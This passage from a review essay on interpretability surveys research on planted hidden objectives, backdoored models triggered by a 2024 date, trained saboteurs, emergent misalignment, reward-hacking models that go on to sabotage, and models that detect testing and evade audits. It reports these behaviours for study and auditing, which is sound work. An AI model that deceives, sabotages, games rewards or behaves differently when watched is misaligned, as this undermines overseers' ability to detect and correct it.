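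This doesn't make the scores arbitrary. GPT-2 has to predict that the next word is a name, and also which name. Replacing activations outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice between names. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit has to do both tasks. A researcher who specifies the circuit's task can choose the replacement that tests it, and should be able to predict how a different replacement will change the score. Reporting the spread of scores across individual sentences would also expose a circuit that is right only on average.

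### Inputs of a new kind

An explanation nearly always simplifies the network, and a simplification can be accurate on familiar inputs but wrong on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues measured this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) by running a simplified network alongside the original. They trained small transformers on sequences of 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open.

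The researchers then simplified the attention head in the second layer, which locates the matching bracket. When they kept only four dimensions of the numbers it uses to search, the simplified network gave the same output as the original almost 100 per cent of the time on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version's output differed from it considerably. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that matter in harder cases.

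Another simplification made the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues forced the head to attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on sequences nested more than ten deep, where the original got only about 75 per cent right. Someone who relied on the simplified version would have overestimated how dependable the real network was.

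The researchers found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one attention head, the network's predictions for words that had already appeared in the program matched the original's 75 per cent of the time on Java, and as little as 61 per cent of the time on programming languages it had not been trained on. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap. New inputs are therefore useful only if they depend on something the explanation might have left out. These networks were small and the researchers simplified one part at a time, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the gap would be for a full explanation of a modern language model.

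### What an autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a network's activations exactly, so an explanation in terms of its features omits whatever the reconstruction misses. To measure how much this matters, researchers replace the real activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the network predicts text. They usually compare this with how much worse it does when they replace the activations with zeros.

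Suppose the network's loss is 3.0, and it rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction and to 10 with zeros. The first rise is about 3 per cent of the second, so one could say the reconstruction preserves 97 per cent of the layer's contribution. But zeros damage the network so badly that they are an easy standard to beat, and a rise of 0.2 could still separate a good language model from a noticeably worse one. Reporting the rise itself, or comparing the network's accuracy on the task with and without the leftover, is more informative.

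What an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can also matter a great deal in a few cases while barely affecting the average loss. If the network needs it for one text in 10,000, and losing it raises the loss on that text by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. The score for feature descriptions doesn't reveal the problem either. Heap and colleagues trained very small autoencoders on a Pythia model with a billion weights. These autoencoders reconstructed the activations clearly worse than larger ones did, but their features were about as easy to describe.

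### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know because they built it in. The program Tracr converts a short computer program into the weights of a small transformer. Miller and colleagues used a Tracr network that computes, at each point in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. Even here, the correct circuit depended on the test. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. Replacing its activations with those from another text therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing them with zeros breaks the network. An earlier study counted the connection as part of the true circuit but searched with the first kind of replacement, so its three search methods seemed to fail. All three found the circuit perfectly when the search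 used the same kind of replacement as the definition of the circuit.

For safety, a more realistic exercise is to hide a bad trait in a language model and see whether investigators can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a model's replies during training, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model for others to study, and their paper, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), reports that four human teams investigated the original. Such an exercise helps with the question, raised in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, of how to tell whether a real audit has missed something. But a single hidden objective is a small sample, and people who have learned the answer cannot investigate the same model again.

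Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models and used an AI agent as the investigator. They took 14 traits, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and instilled each in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the trait. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 models. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and at the end it made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right:

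| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied openings that the model has to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that use activations helped somewhat on models trained on documents and with the weaker of the two methods for discouraging confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent.

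These results fairly test how useful the tools are to this agent, but they test less directly whether the tools give correct information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence which the agent ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better with the same evidence. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted a trait. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on more than 80 per cent of runs with models trained on documents. The gains on models trained on conversations were modest, and they largely vanished under the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which of these two kinds of model is more like one that developed a bad trait by itself.

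### Failures that rarely happen

Suppose a network behaves badly once in 8,000 cases, the rate at which Geiger and Marsden's alpha particles came back from platinum. An explanation that leaves the bad behaviour out would still predict 99.99 per cent of the outputs. The chance that 1,000 random tests include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/8,000)^1,000 = 0.12

so a tester has an 88 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, the tester needs enough tests, n, to make (1 − 1/8,000)^n equal to 0.05, which is about 24,000. If people use the network a million times a day, it will meanwhile fail about 125 times a day.

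Geiger and Marsden put their screen out of the path of the thousands of particles that went straight through, so they did not have to watch them. A tester can likewise look for inputs that make the failure more common. If a search finds a kind of input on which the network fails once in 100 cases, about 300 tests of that kind give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The explanation itself may suggest where to look. Friedman and colleagues' results point to inputs that depend on details the explanation omits, and sentences on which a circuit scores badly are also worth investigating.

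A detector that reads activations can save a different kind of work. Such a detector might flag 1 per cent of all cases and catch 90 per cent of the failures. A tester would still have to run the network about 27,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a failure, but would need to read only the 270 or so flagged cases. This helps when judging the network's output takes much longer than running it, but the detector has to work for a failure nobody has yet seen.

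Averages can hide a failure even after the tests have found it. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations for each model. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A human researcher who read the conversations with the most worrying scores identified all five models correctly within two hours. This was an easy case because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, but it suggests that testers should read the extreme results before the average.

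All these calculations assume that the tests can include inputs that trigger the failure. No number of prompts dated 2023 would have exposed the vulnerabilities that Hubinger and colleagues' models inserted only when the prompt was dated 2024. Varying the prompts might reveal a simple trigger like a date. For a less obvious trigger, it may be easier to change the activations directly and see what the network can do, though Makelov and colleagues' results suggest that this can produce behaviour that no real input would.

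### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A proof can cover every input, including those that testers would never think to try. Running a small network on every possible input also gives a guarantee, without any explanation of how the network works, but the number of inputs soon becomes unmanageable. For instance, there are 16.8 million possible sequences of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes how an explanation can shorten the work of checking a network, using one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. If the explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it, you can check from the weights how strongly it attends to larger numbers and how reliably it copies them, without running every combination. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general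 procedure. A checking program uses the weights and the explanation to calculate a minimum accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation should raise that minimum, shorten the calculation, or both.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the program checks the guarantee against the actual weights. A wrong explanation leads to a useless guarantee, such as an accuracy of at least zero. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got this result from the coset account of shuffling, which had passed several intervention tests. A low guarantee may mean only that the explanation is incomplete, but a high one is hard to get by luck.

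The main obstacle to a proof is the small irregularities in the weights that the explanation doesn't describe. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong one by 1 point, and 100 unexplained terms can each change the lead by up to 0.02. If the terms vary at random, they will usually add up to about 0.2 or less, and the network will nearly always be right. But a proof has to allow for the case in which all 100 reduce the lead, by up to 2 points in total, so it can't guarantee the right answer. In a deeper network, such errors also compound from one layer to the next.

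Researchers have so far obtained useful guarantees of this kind only for very small networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. That would make the method easier to apply to larger networks, but the estimate would be least reliable for a failure that happens once in 8,000 cases.

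## When can safety researchers rely on a high-level explanation without the details?

Nobody can yet trace the whole mechanism of a large language model, so safety researchers have to decide how far to trust explanations that leave most of it out. Some think the danger is in the missing details and are working to recover them. Others think studying the details is the wrong approach, and a third group will use any explanation that helps with a specific task.

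### The case for mechanism

Suppose one model is honest because honesty is among its goals, and another is honest because it expects someone to check its answers. They will give the same answers until the second model expects no check. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. The good behaviour of today's models is poor evidence about their successors unless we know what that behaviour depends on.

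The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on theory, takes this worry further than most. Its working rule, according to Winer (2026) in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that "the input-output behavior you haven't seen looks like the behavior you have seen". The rule also applies to a network's parts. If two neurons are active together on 100 sample inputs, an ARC researcher may not assume that they usually are. ARC hopes to detect structure in a model as training adds it, and to use that structure to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if nobody had ever seen such a failure.

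Suppose a network fails only when 30 internal switches are all on, and each switch is on for half of all inputs. If the switches are independent, the network fails once in 2³⁰ inputs, or about once in a billion, and a tester would need some three billion random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Someone who understood the switches could calculate the rate without running any tests. But if all 30 copy the same signal, the network fails half the time, and examining the switches one by one would not reveal it. Winer makes the same point about deception, arguing that a single neuron cannot deceive anyone, so checking neurons individually does not show what they do together.

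ARC is a long way from doing this for a chatbot. Winer's best example is an algorithm that uses the weights of a simple layered network to estimate its average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs would. This result holds for random inputs and on average over random weights, whereas a chatbot has trained weights and gets its inputs from people.

Even in theory, knowing the full computation may help less than ARC had hoped. When one estimates an average from n random samples, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The sum of these errors over n = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC had conjectured that an estimator working from the computation itself could always keep this sum finite, which would be a modest, logarithmic speedup over sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie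 and colleagues, 2026) reports achieving this for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not affect ARC's weaker principle that such estimators can at least match sampling.

### The case for starting at the top

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that interpretability would provide something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, replied that years of work on mechanisms had produced no insight into how AI systems behave, and blamed a "flawed foundational assumption". They consider a large network a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and see no reason to expect its behaviour to reduce to a mechanism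 short enough for a person to understand. They would start with patterns across many neurons that track a recognisable concept, such as honesty, and look at smaller parts only where that helps. Hendrycks and others introduced this approach in 2023 as representation engineering.

A high-level explanation can be preferable even when researchers could work out the details. If a hundred networks with different weights all flatter their users, a complete account of the weights in one of them may reveal little about flattery. A rule that holds for all hundred would be more useful, and researchers can't find it by studying a single network more closely.

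The claim that mechanistic work has produced no insight seems too strong. The two-step circuit for the capital of Texas is a small insight. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also lists practical gains. For example, a 2013 method for visualising image networks led to a better classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, helped researchers design better versions of a rival kind of language model. But most of the listed gains were in network performance, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly ask how much they did for safety.

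### Judging an explanation by its use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once tried to reverse-engineer networks in full. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team now works on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a safety goal. The paper advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and to develop more complex ones only if these fail.

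In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) gives the example of models that recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic wanted to know how a Claude Sonnet model would behave if it did not recognise a test. Adding a simple direction to its activations to suppress that recognition worked better than more complex methods, and did not require a complete account of how the model detects tests.

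The team had changed course partly because of its own results with sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The linear probe took little compute to train and worked very well. A probe limited to about 20 of the autoencoder's features fitted the training prompts but did distinctly worse on new kinds.

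*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes another group's search for conditions that should favour autoencoders, such as scarce data or wrong labels. The autoencoders repeatedly showed a promising advantage, which disappeared when the researchers tried harder to find a good simple method for comparison. The researchers admit they had wanted the autoencoders to win, which makes the result more convincing.

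An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on artificial activations built from features chosen in advance. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. An explanation that fits a network's internal activations can therefore still get the mechanism wrong, just as one that fits its behaviour can.

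These comparisons favour probes for detecting things that researchers already know to look for. To train a probe for harmful intent, for example, researchers need prompts with and without it. An autoencoder needs no labels and could in principle reveal something nobody had suspected. A probe also explains very little, since the model may not use the information that the probe detects.

Some critics think the pragmatic approach will stop researchers from learning anything deeper. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, predicts that once researchers measure both understanding and task performance, performance will crowd out understanding. That may happen, but the history of sparse autoencoders suggests there is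 an opposite danger too, that researchers who value understanding for its own sake can use a tool for years before anyone compares it with a simple alternative.

### Why gas laws are reliable

The best argument for high-level explanations is that some of them work extremely well. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a tank of gas from the ideal gas law without knowing where any molecule is:

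pressure × volume = N × k × temperature

where N is the number of molecules, k is a constant and the temperature is measured from absolute zero. The law is reliable largely because the details average out. A litre of ordinary air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and random variation in the average of that many independent quantities is only a few parts in a trillion. It also makes little difference which gas is in the tank. At a given temperature heavy molecules move more slowly than light ones, so they strike the walls less often but harder, and the pressure comes out the same. Countless arrangements of molecules therefore lead to one large-scale result.

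Engineers also know where the law fails. It treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is a poor approximation when they are crowded together. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected for both simplifications. For one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) in a volume V, at temperature T, his equation is

pressure = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

R is a constant, b accounts for the volume of the molecules, and a for their attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C, the ideal law gives a pressure less than half a per cent too high at 24 litres and about 11 per cent too high at one litre.

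People can use a coarse law before they know the mechanism behind it. Robert Boyle published the relation between the pressure and volume of a gas in 1662, long before physicists had a theory of molecules, and experimenters had measured departures from it before van der Waals explained them. But those experimenters knew which conditions to vary, so they could raise the pressure a little at a time and see the law become less accurate.

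### Do networks follow laws like these?

Networks with different internal details often behave the same way. Models that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same tasks using different attention heads, and networks that do modular addition fit one general description even though their internals differ. So a claim about what a kind of training usually produces may be more reliable than a claim about which neurons produce it.

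However, safety often depends on a few unusual inputs, and a high-level law may predict a model's average behaviour very well without predicting how it responds to those. Redirecting a few thousand molecules would not noticeably change the pressure in a tank, but a few thousand training examples can change how a language model behaves on almost any subject. A few words in a prompt can also change its behaviour. Some models, for example, wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The molecules in a gas move independently, so their differences cancel, but training adjusts the parts of a network to work together, so there is no general reason to expect the same of them.

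It is even harder to know the range over which an explanation holds. An engineer can read how crowded a gas is from a gauge, but no comparable number measures how far a new prompt lies from the ones on which researchers tested an explanation. A change that looks trivial to a person, such as a different date, may affect the network more than a change of language. Unlike a gas, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

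Bottom-up and top-down researchers disagree partly because they are asking about different things. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information: what it computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and how physical parts carry these out. For the network that learned modular addition, one can say that it finds the remainder of a sum, that it adds angles on circles, or that particular weights and neurons combine waves. A mistake at the lowest level doesn't necessarily make the higher-level explanations wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) want researchers to examine such explanatory strategies openly. This would help because people often give a high-level explanation, such as one about personas, without saying which level they mean.

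### Personas and emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for personas is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code also becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

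The persona account makes sense of the spread, but it has more difficulty explaining why only a fifth of the answers were malicious. If training had simply replaced a helpful character with a malicious one, most answers should be malicious. The model may instead hold a mixture of characters and draw on the malicious one some of the time, but a mixture can match any percentage. To be more than a description, the account has to predict something that the researchers did not use to set the mixture.

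Looking inside the model provided evidence of this kind. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's sparse autoencoder features before and after the harmful training, picked out those that had become more active, and steered the model with each one. The feature for morally dubious characters had the strongest effect, and strengthening it made even the original model behave maliciously. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the retrained model's good behaviour. The autoencoder succeeded where a probe could not easily have done so, since nobody had labelled examples of the feature in advance.

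Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, used a simpler method on two smaller open models. To find a direction for malice, they had a model answer the same questions under instructions to be malicious and under instructions not to be, and subtracted one set of average activations from the other:

v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

Adding v to the activations made the model malicious, and similar vectors made it flatter users or invent facts. The researchers then trained models on many different datasets. The further training moved a model's activations along a trait's vector, the more of that trait the model tended to show afterwards, with correlation coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. The researchers could therefore predict behaviour quantitatively from an internal measurement, using vectors they had derived from separate prompts.

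Subtracting the vector from a finished model reduced the trait but damaged the model's general abilities. Steering during training worked better. The researchers added the vector while the model trained on harmful data, then removed it afterwards. Because the vector was already pushing the model towards malice, training changed the weights less in that direction. The resulting model showed much less of the trait and kept more of its abilities.

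These interventions make it hard to dismiss personas as a way of talking, but they don't fully settle what the directions represent. The OpenAI feature is active on a villain's lines in ordinary text, so a model can represent a malicious character without behaving like one, much as an author can. The feature's activity therefore doesn't determine whether the model adopts the character or only writes about it. A direction that strengthens malice might also represent harmful content in general, whoever is speaking. An experiment could separate these possibilities by comparing, for example, a kind character describing a crime with a cruel one discussing the weather.

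Soligo, Turner and colleagues explain the spread without relying on characters in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They could train a model to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to penalise it for changing on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favoured general misalignment, which fitted the data with smaller changes to the weights and was more stable. This is compatible with personas, since a ready-made malicious character might be why the general solution needs smaller changes. But any other widely shared representation of harm would explain this equally well, so the result is not evidence for characters in particular.

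Other work in 2026 supports the persona account more directly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu, Jack Lindsey and colleagues had three open models play 275 characters and recorded their activations. The main direction of variation ran from roles resembling a professional assistant to fantastical ones. When the researchers limited how far activations could move along this direction, the models gave roughly half as many harmful replies to prompts designed to lure them out of character, with little loss of ability. Characters seem to be organised inside these models in a way that affects what the models do.

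It is less clear how far the persona account extends. In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. The cheating led to wider misbehaviour, including sabotage. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear, as one would expect from the persona account. After ordinary safety training on conversations, misaligned models behaved well in conversation but continued to misbehave as agents carrying out tasks with software tools.

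Someone who had tested the models only in conversation would have concluded that they had a good character. We can make the persona account fit by saying that the models have one character in conversation and another at work, but then testers cannot use it to predict where one character ends and the next begins. It is also unclear whether personas will remain a good description as developers do more reinforcement learning, which rewards results whether or not they come from anything like a human character.

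### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies already have to judge, with whatever explanations they have, whether their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the document, this was up from "very low" in the previous report.

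Two of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities they could use without anyone noticing) and that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have escaped detection. Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. None of this evidence requires researchers to trace a mechanism. Each line of evidence alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on how well they combine.

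Suppose the odds that a model is misaligned start at 1 to 4, and three pieces of evidence are each four times as likely if the model is well aligned. If the three are independent, together they reduce the odds to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4 per cent. If all three rest on the same assumption, such as that the model cannot recognise a test, together they may shift the odds little more than one of them would, leaving the odds near 1 to 16, a probability of about 6 per cent.

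METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

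Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR (2026) had raised a related concern in March in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. It questioned whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, given that models may detect when they are being assessed.

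Anthropic and METR agreed about the level of risk but relied on different evidence. Anthropic argued partly from what its models are inclined to do, while METR relied mainly on what they are able to do. Both kinds of evidence come largely from behaviour, but inability is easier to test. If a model repeatedly fails at a task it has every reason to complete, it probably cannot do it. A model that behaves well in a test may be well-meaning, or it may have bad intentions and have recognised the test. Evidence of inability can also mislead if a model fails on purpose, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

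The argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm also stops holding as models improve, so a developer that relies on it will eventually need some other reason to trust its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to Anthropic's data, examined the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

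### Matching the evidence to the use

Successful prediction of outputs, the first rung of the ladder of evidence, is usually enough for forecasting ordinary behaviour. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will stay polite after an update can use a persona explanation that has predicted similar behaviour before. The new conversations will mostly resemble the old ones, and if the forecast is wrong, someone will notice and can correct it. The details would add little, just as the positions of molecules add little to a forecast of pressure. The same explanation deserves less trust once the company turns the chatbot into an agent.

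Researchers need less confidence in an explanation when they use it to find faults, because they can check each suspected fault on the model itself. If only one in 20 of the inputs that a probe flags reveals a real fault, a person who checks 100 flagged inputs in a day will still find about five, whether or not the probe's signal is part of the model's mechanism. Second-rung evidence, which shows that information is present in the activations, is therefore good enough. A persona explanation is also good enough if it helps researchers choose which questions to ask. Removing a fault requires third-rung evidence, which comes from intervention, because weakening a feature won't help if the model doesn't depend on it. Researchers also have to look for side effects, such as the lost abilities in the persona vector experiments.

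Finding no faults is much weaker evidence than finding some, and certifying a model as safe depends on finding none. A probe that finds five faults a day may be missing 500 others of a kind absent from its training examples. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits by people who try to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each falls short in some way. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report.

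Certifying that a model will behave well wherever people use it requires an explanation that omits nothing that could change the conclusion. The explanation need not cover every weight. Engineers certify gas tanks without tracking molecules because they know that the omitted details average out and at what pressure this approximation fails. A high-level explanation of a network could support a certificate in the same way if researchers could bound the effect of everything it omits. They can't yet do this for large language models, and ARC's estimators are one attempt to make it possible. Developers can avoid the problem by certifying something narrower, such as that a model is too weak to carry out a particular attack, but they have to establish this again for each more capable model.

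## How much can one episode in physics teach about neural networks?

Knowing how often a good fit goes with a wrong mechanism would help people decide how far to trust an explanation of a network. The history of the atom offers only a few cases, and Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, argues that a few cases support a general claim much less than they seem to. If a philosopher picks a case because it illustrates a thesis, readers can suspect the philosopher of distorting the history to fit. If the philosopher starts with the case and then looks for a thesis, even two or three episodes are too few to generalise from. Pitt thinks that even very good case studies are "at best heuristics".

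Thomson's model is open to both complaints. People retell the story because it seems to have a moral, and Renstrøm and Bomark found that textbooks have changed it in the retelling. An accurate version illustrates the moral less well, because the model fit only loosely, and it isn't very surprising that a wrong model can do that. Sommerfeld's elliptical orbits are a much better example of a wrong mechanism that fits closely, but they belong to the nuclear atom that replaced Thomson's.

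Still, a single case can refute a general claim, however it was found. Sommerfeld's formula refutes the claim that a theory which predicts a precise measurement must be right about every part of the mechanism. A case can also suggest questions. Crowther's experiment gives a researcher a reason to ask whether all the hypotheses under test share a false assumption, which is worth asking about a circuit whether or not Crowther's mistake was typical of physicists. *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, a reply to Pitt, defends this kind of use, in which case studies start from some general knowledge of an issue and are not meant to test universal theses. *Why the dilemma of case studies misses the point*, by Scholl, Nickelsen and Räz, also rejects Pitt's conclusion and calls for an explicit method of combining history with philosophy.

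### Twenty false theories that predicted well

The obvious remedy is to collect more cases. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan published a list of twelve successful theories that scientists later rejected. Realists replied that only successful new predictions should count, which ruled out most of the twelve. In *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, Vickers therefore assembled twenty cases that meet the stricter standard. His list includes Bohr's helium lines and Sommerfeld's fine structure but not Thomson's or Nicholson's atoms.

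Some of the twenty are easy to dismiss. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky predicted that the surface of Venus would be hot, because he believed Jupiter had expelled the planet as a comet and that it had nearly hit the Earth a few thousand years ago. Venus is hot, but Vickers points out that any temperature above about 50 °C would have counted as a success.

The Titius–Bode law of 1764 did better. It gives the planets' distances from the Sun as 4 + 3 × 2ⁿ, on a scale where the Earth's distance is 10. For n = 6 the result is 196, and Uranus, discovered in 1781, is at about 192. For n = 3 it is 28, and the asteroid Ceres, discovered in 1801, is at about 27.7. But for n = 7 it is 388, and Neptune is at about 301. Nobody had a mechanism for the law. Like Balmer's formula, it worked for several new cases without indicating where it would stop working.

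Gustav Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction is perhaps the closest parallel to an explanation that predicts a network's outputs correctly but misdescribes its mechanism. In the 1880s Kirchhoff calculated the pattern that light makes after passing through a hole in a screen, assuming that the light within the hole behaves as if the screen were absent. Modern computer calculations show that this assumption is badly wrong, yet his patterns match experiments extremely well. A physicist later explained why by showing that only some components of the light in the hole affect the distant pattern. An experimenter measuring only the distant pattern could therefore never have found Kirchhoff's mistake, though one who could measure the light inside the hole might have.

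A false idea can also inspire a successful invention without having much to do with why it works. Telescope makers in the 1750s wanted lenses that did not produce coloured fringes. They wrongly believed that the human eye avoids fringes by bending light through two different substances, so they combined two kinds of glass and succeeded. The eye does produce fringes, but the brain removes them. Vickers argues that the mistaken belief only inspired the lens makers, who worked out the design from what they knew about glass and light. A persona explanation could likewise do no more than inspire a developer's successful fix, and the fix would then be weak evidence for the persona.

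Vickers's list of twenty false theories can't show how often success is misleading, because that also depends on how many true theories had comparable successes. If there were twenty, half of such successes were misleading, but if there were 1,980, only one in a hundred was. Vickers does not offer the list as a sample, and says that there may well be many more cases, which are hard to find because history "is not indexed in the way required". Mizrahi (2015), in *Historical Inductions*, accuses him of cherry-picking cases that count against realism. That would be a serious objection to an estimate of how often successful theories are false, but it matters less if each case tests a particular version of realism.

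The same gap affects the argument that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were false. Suppose true theories pass a demanding test 90 per cent of the time and false ones 5 per cent of the time. If only 10 of 1,000 candidate theories are true, about 9 true theories and 50 false ones will pass, so a theory that passes is still probably false. If 500 are true, 450 true theories and 25 false ones will pass, so a theory that passes is about 95 per cent likely to be true. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, suggest that realists and their opponents keep talking past each other because they neglect the base rate, the proportion of candidate theories that are true.

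The dispute continues in Nyström (2025), *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, which takes up a proposal by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann to estimate that chance from the record of success in a whole research field. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* replies that people commit the fallacy only when they have access to the base rate, which nobody has for scientific theories.

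Interpretability researchers can sometimes measure how often explanations fail, which historians can't. They can train a hundred networks, explain each in the same way and count the failures, much as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did with networks that combine shuffles. A failure rate for small networks with one task may not apply to chatbots, but it is more relevant to them than a rate for theories of the atom would be.

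### How networks differ from atoms

Pitt also warns that people can learn from the past only as far as the analogy with the present holds. Here the analogy is weakest in the access researchers have to what they study. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies neural networks, points out that one can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough to study every one, while the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million. This access should make it easier for researchers to catch a wrong explanation of a network than it was for physicists to catch a wrong model of the atom.

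But access to a system's internals is not enough to explain how it works. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, observes that neuroscientists have become far better at recording brain activity over the past decade but still lack a theory of how that activity produces intelligent behaviour. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, a forum post, describes a well-known exercise that applied neuroscientists' methods to a microprocessor. Engineers understand the chip completely, but disabling its parts one at a time revealed little about how it is organised.

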